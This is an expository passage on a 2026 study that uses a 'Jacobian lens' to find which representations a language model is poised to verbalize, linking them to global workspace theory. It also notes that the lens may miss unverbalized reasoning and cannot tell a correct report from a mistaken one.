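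In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study based on what a model can report. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), starts from the fact that people can describe, control and deliberately reason with some of what happens in their brains, though most of it is hidden from them. The study looks for something similar in a language model.

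To find it, Gurnee and colleagues developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. As Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains, it measures how much each internal activation affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The neuroscientists whose theory of human consciousness inspired the work describe the result as "reportable" in their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

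So the researchers choose these representations by their connection with the model's output, a bridging principle much like Chalmers's "global availability". Since the lens selects representations that can be reported, their reportability is not a discovery. If the model also turns out to use them in reasoning, that is a finding, because it might not have. The lens could also miss something that the model uses but never puts into words, perhaps including the rough estimate of 92 in the sum 36 + 59.

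A representation that a model is ready to put into words may also be wrong. If a model has read 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, the lens may show that it is about to give 39 as the next number, but not that 39 is a mistake.
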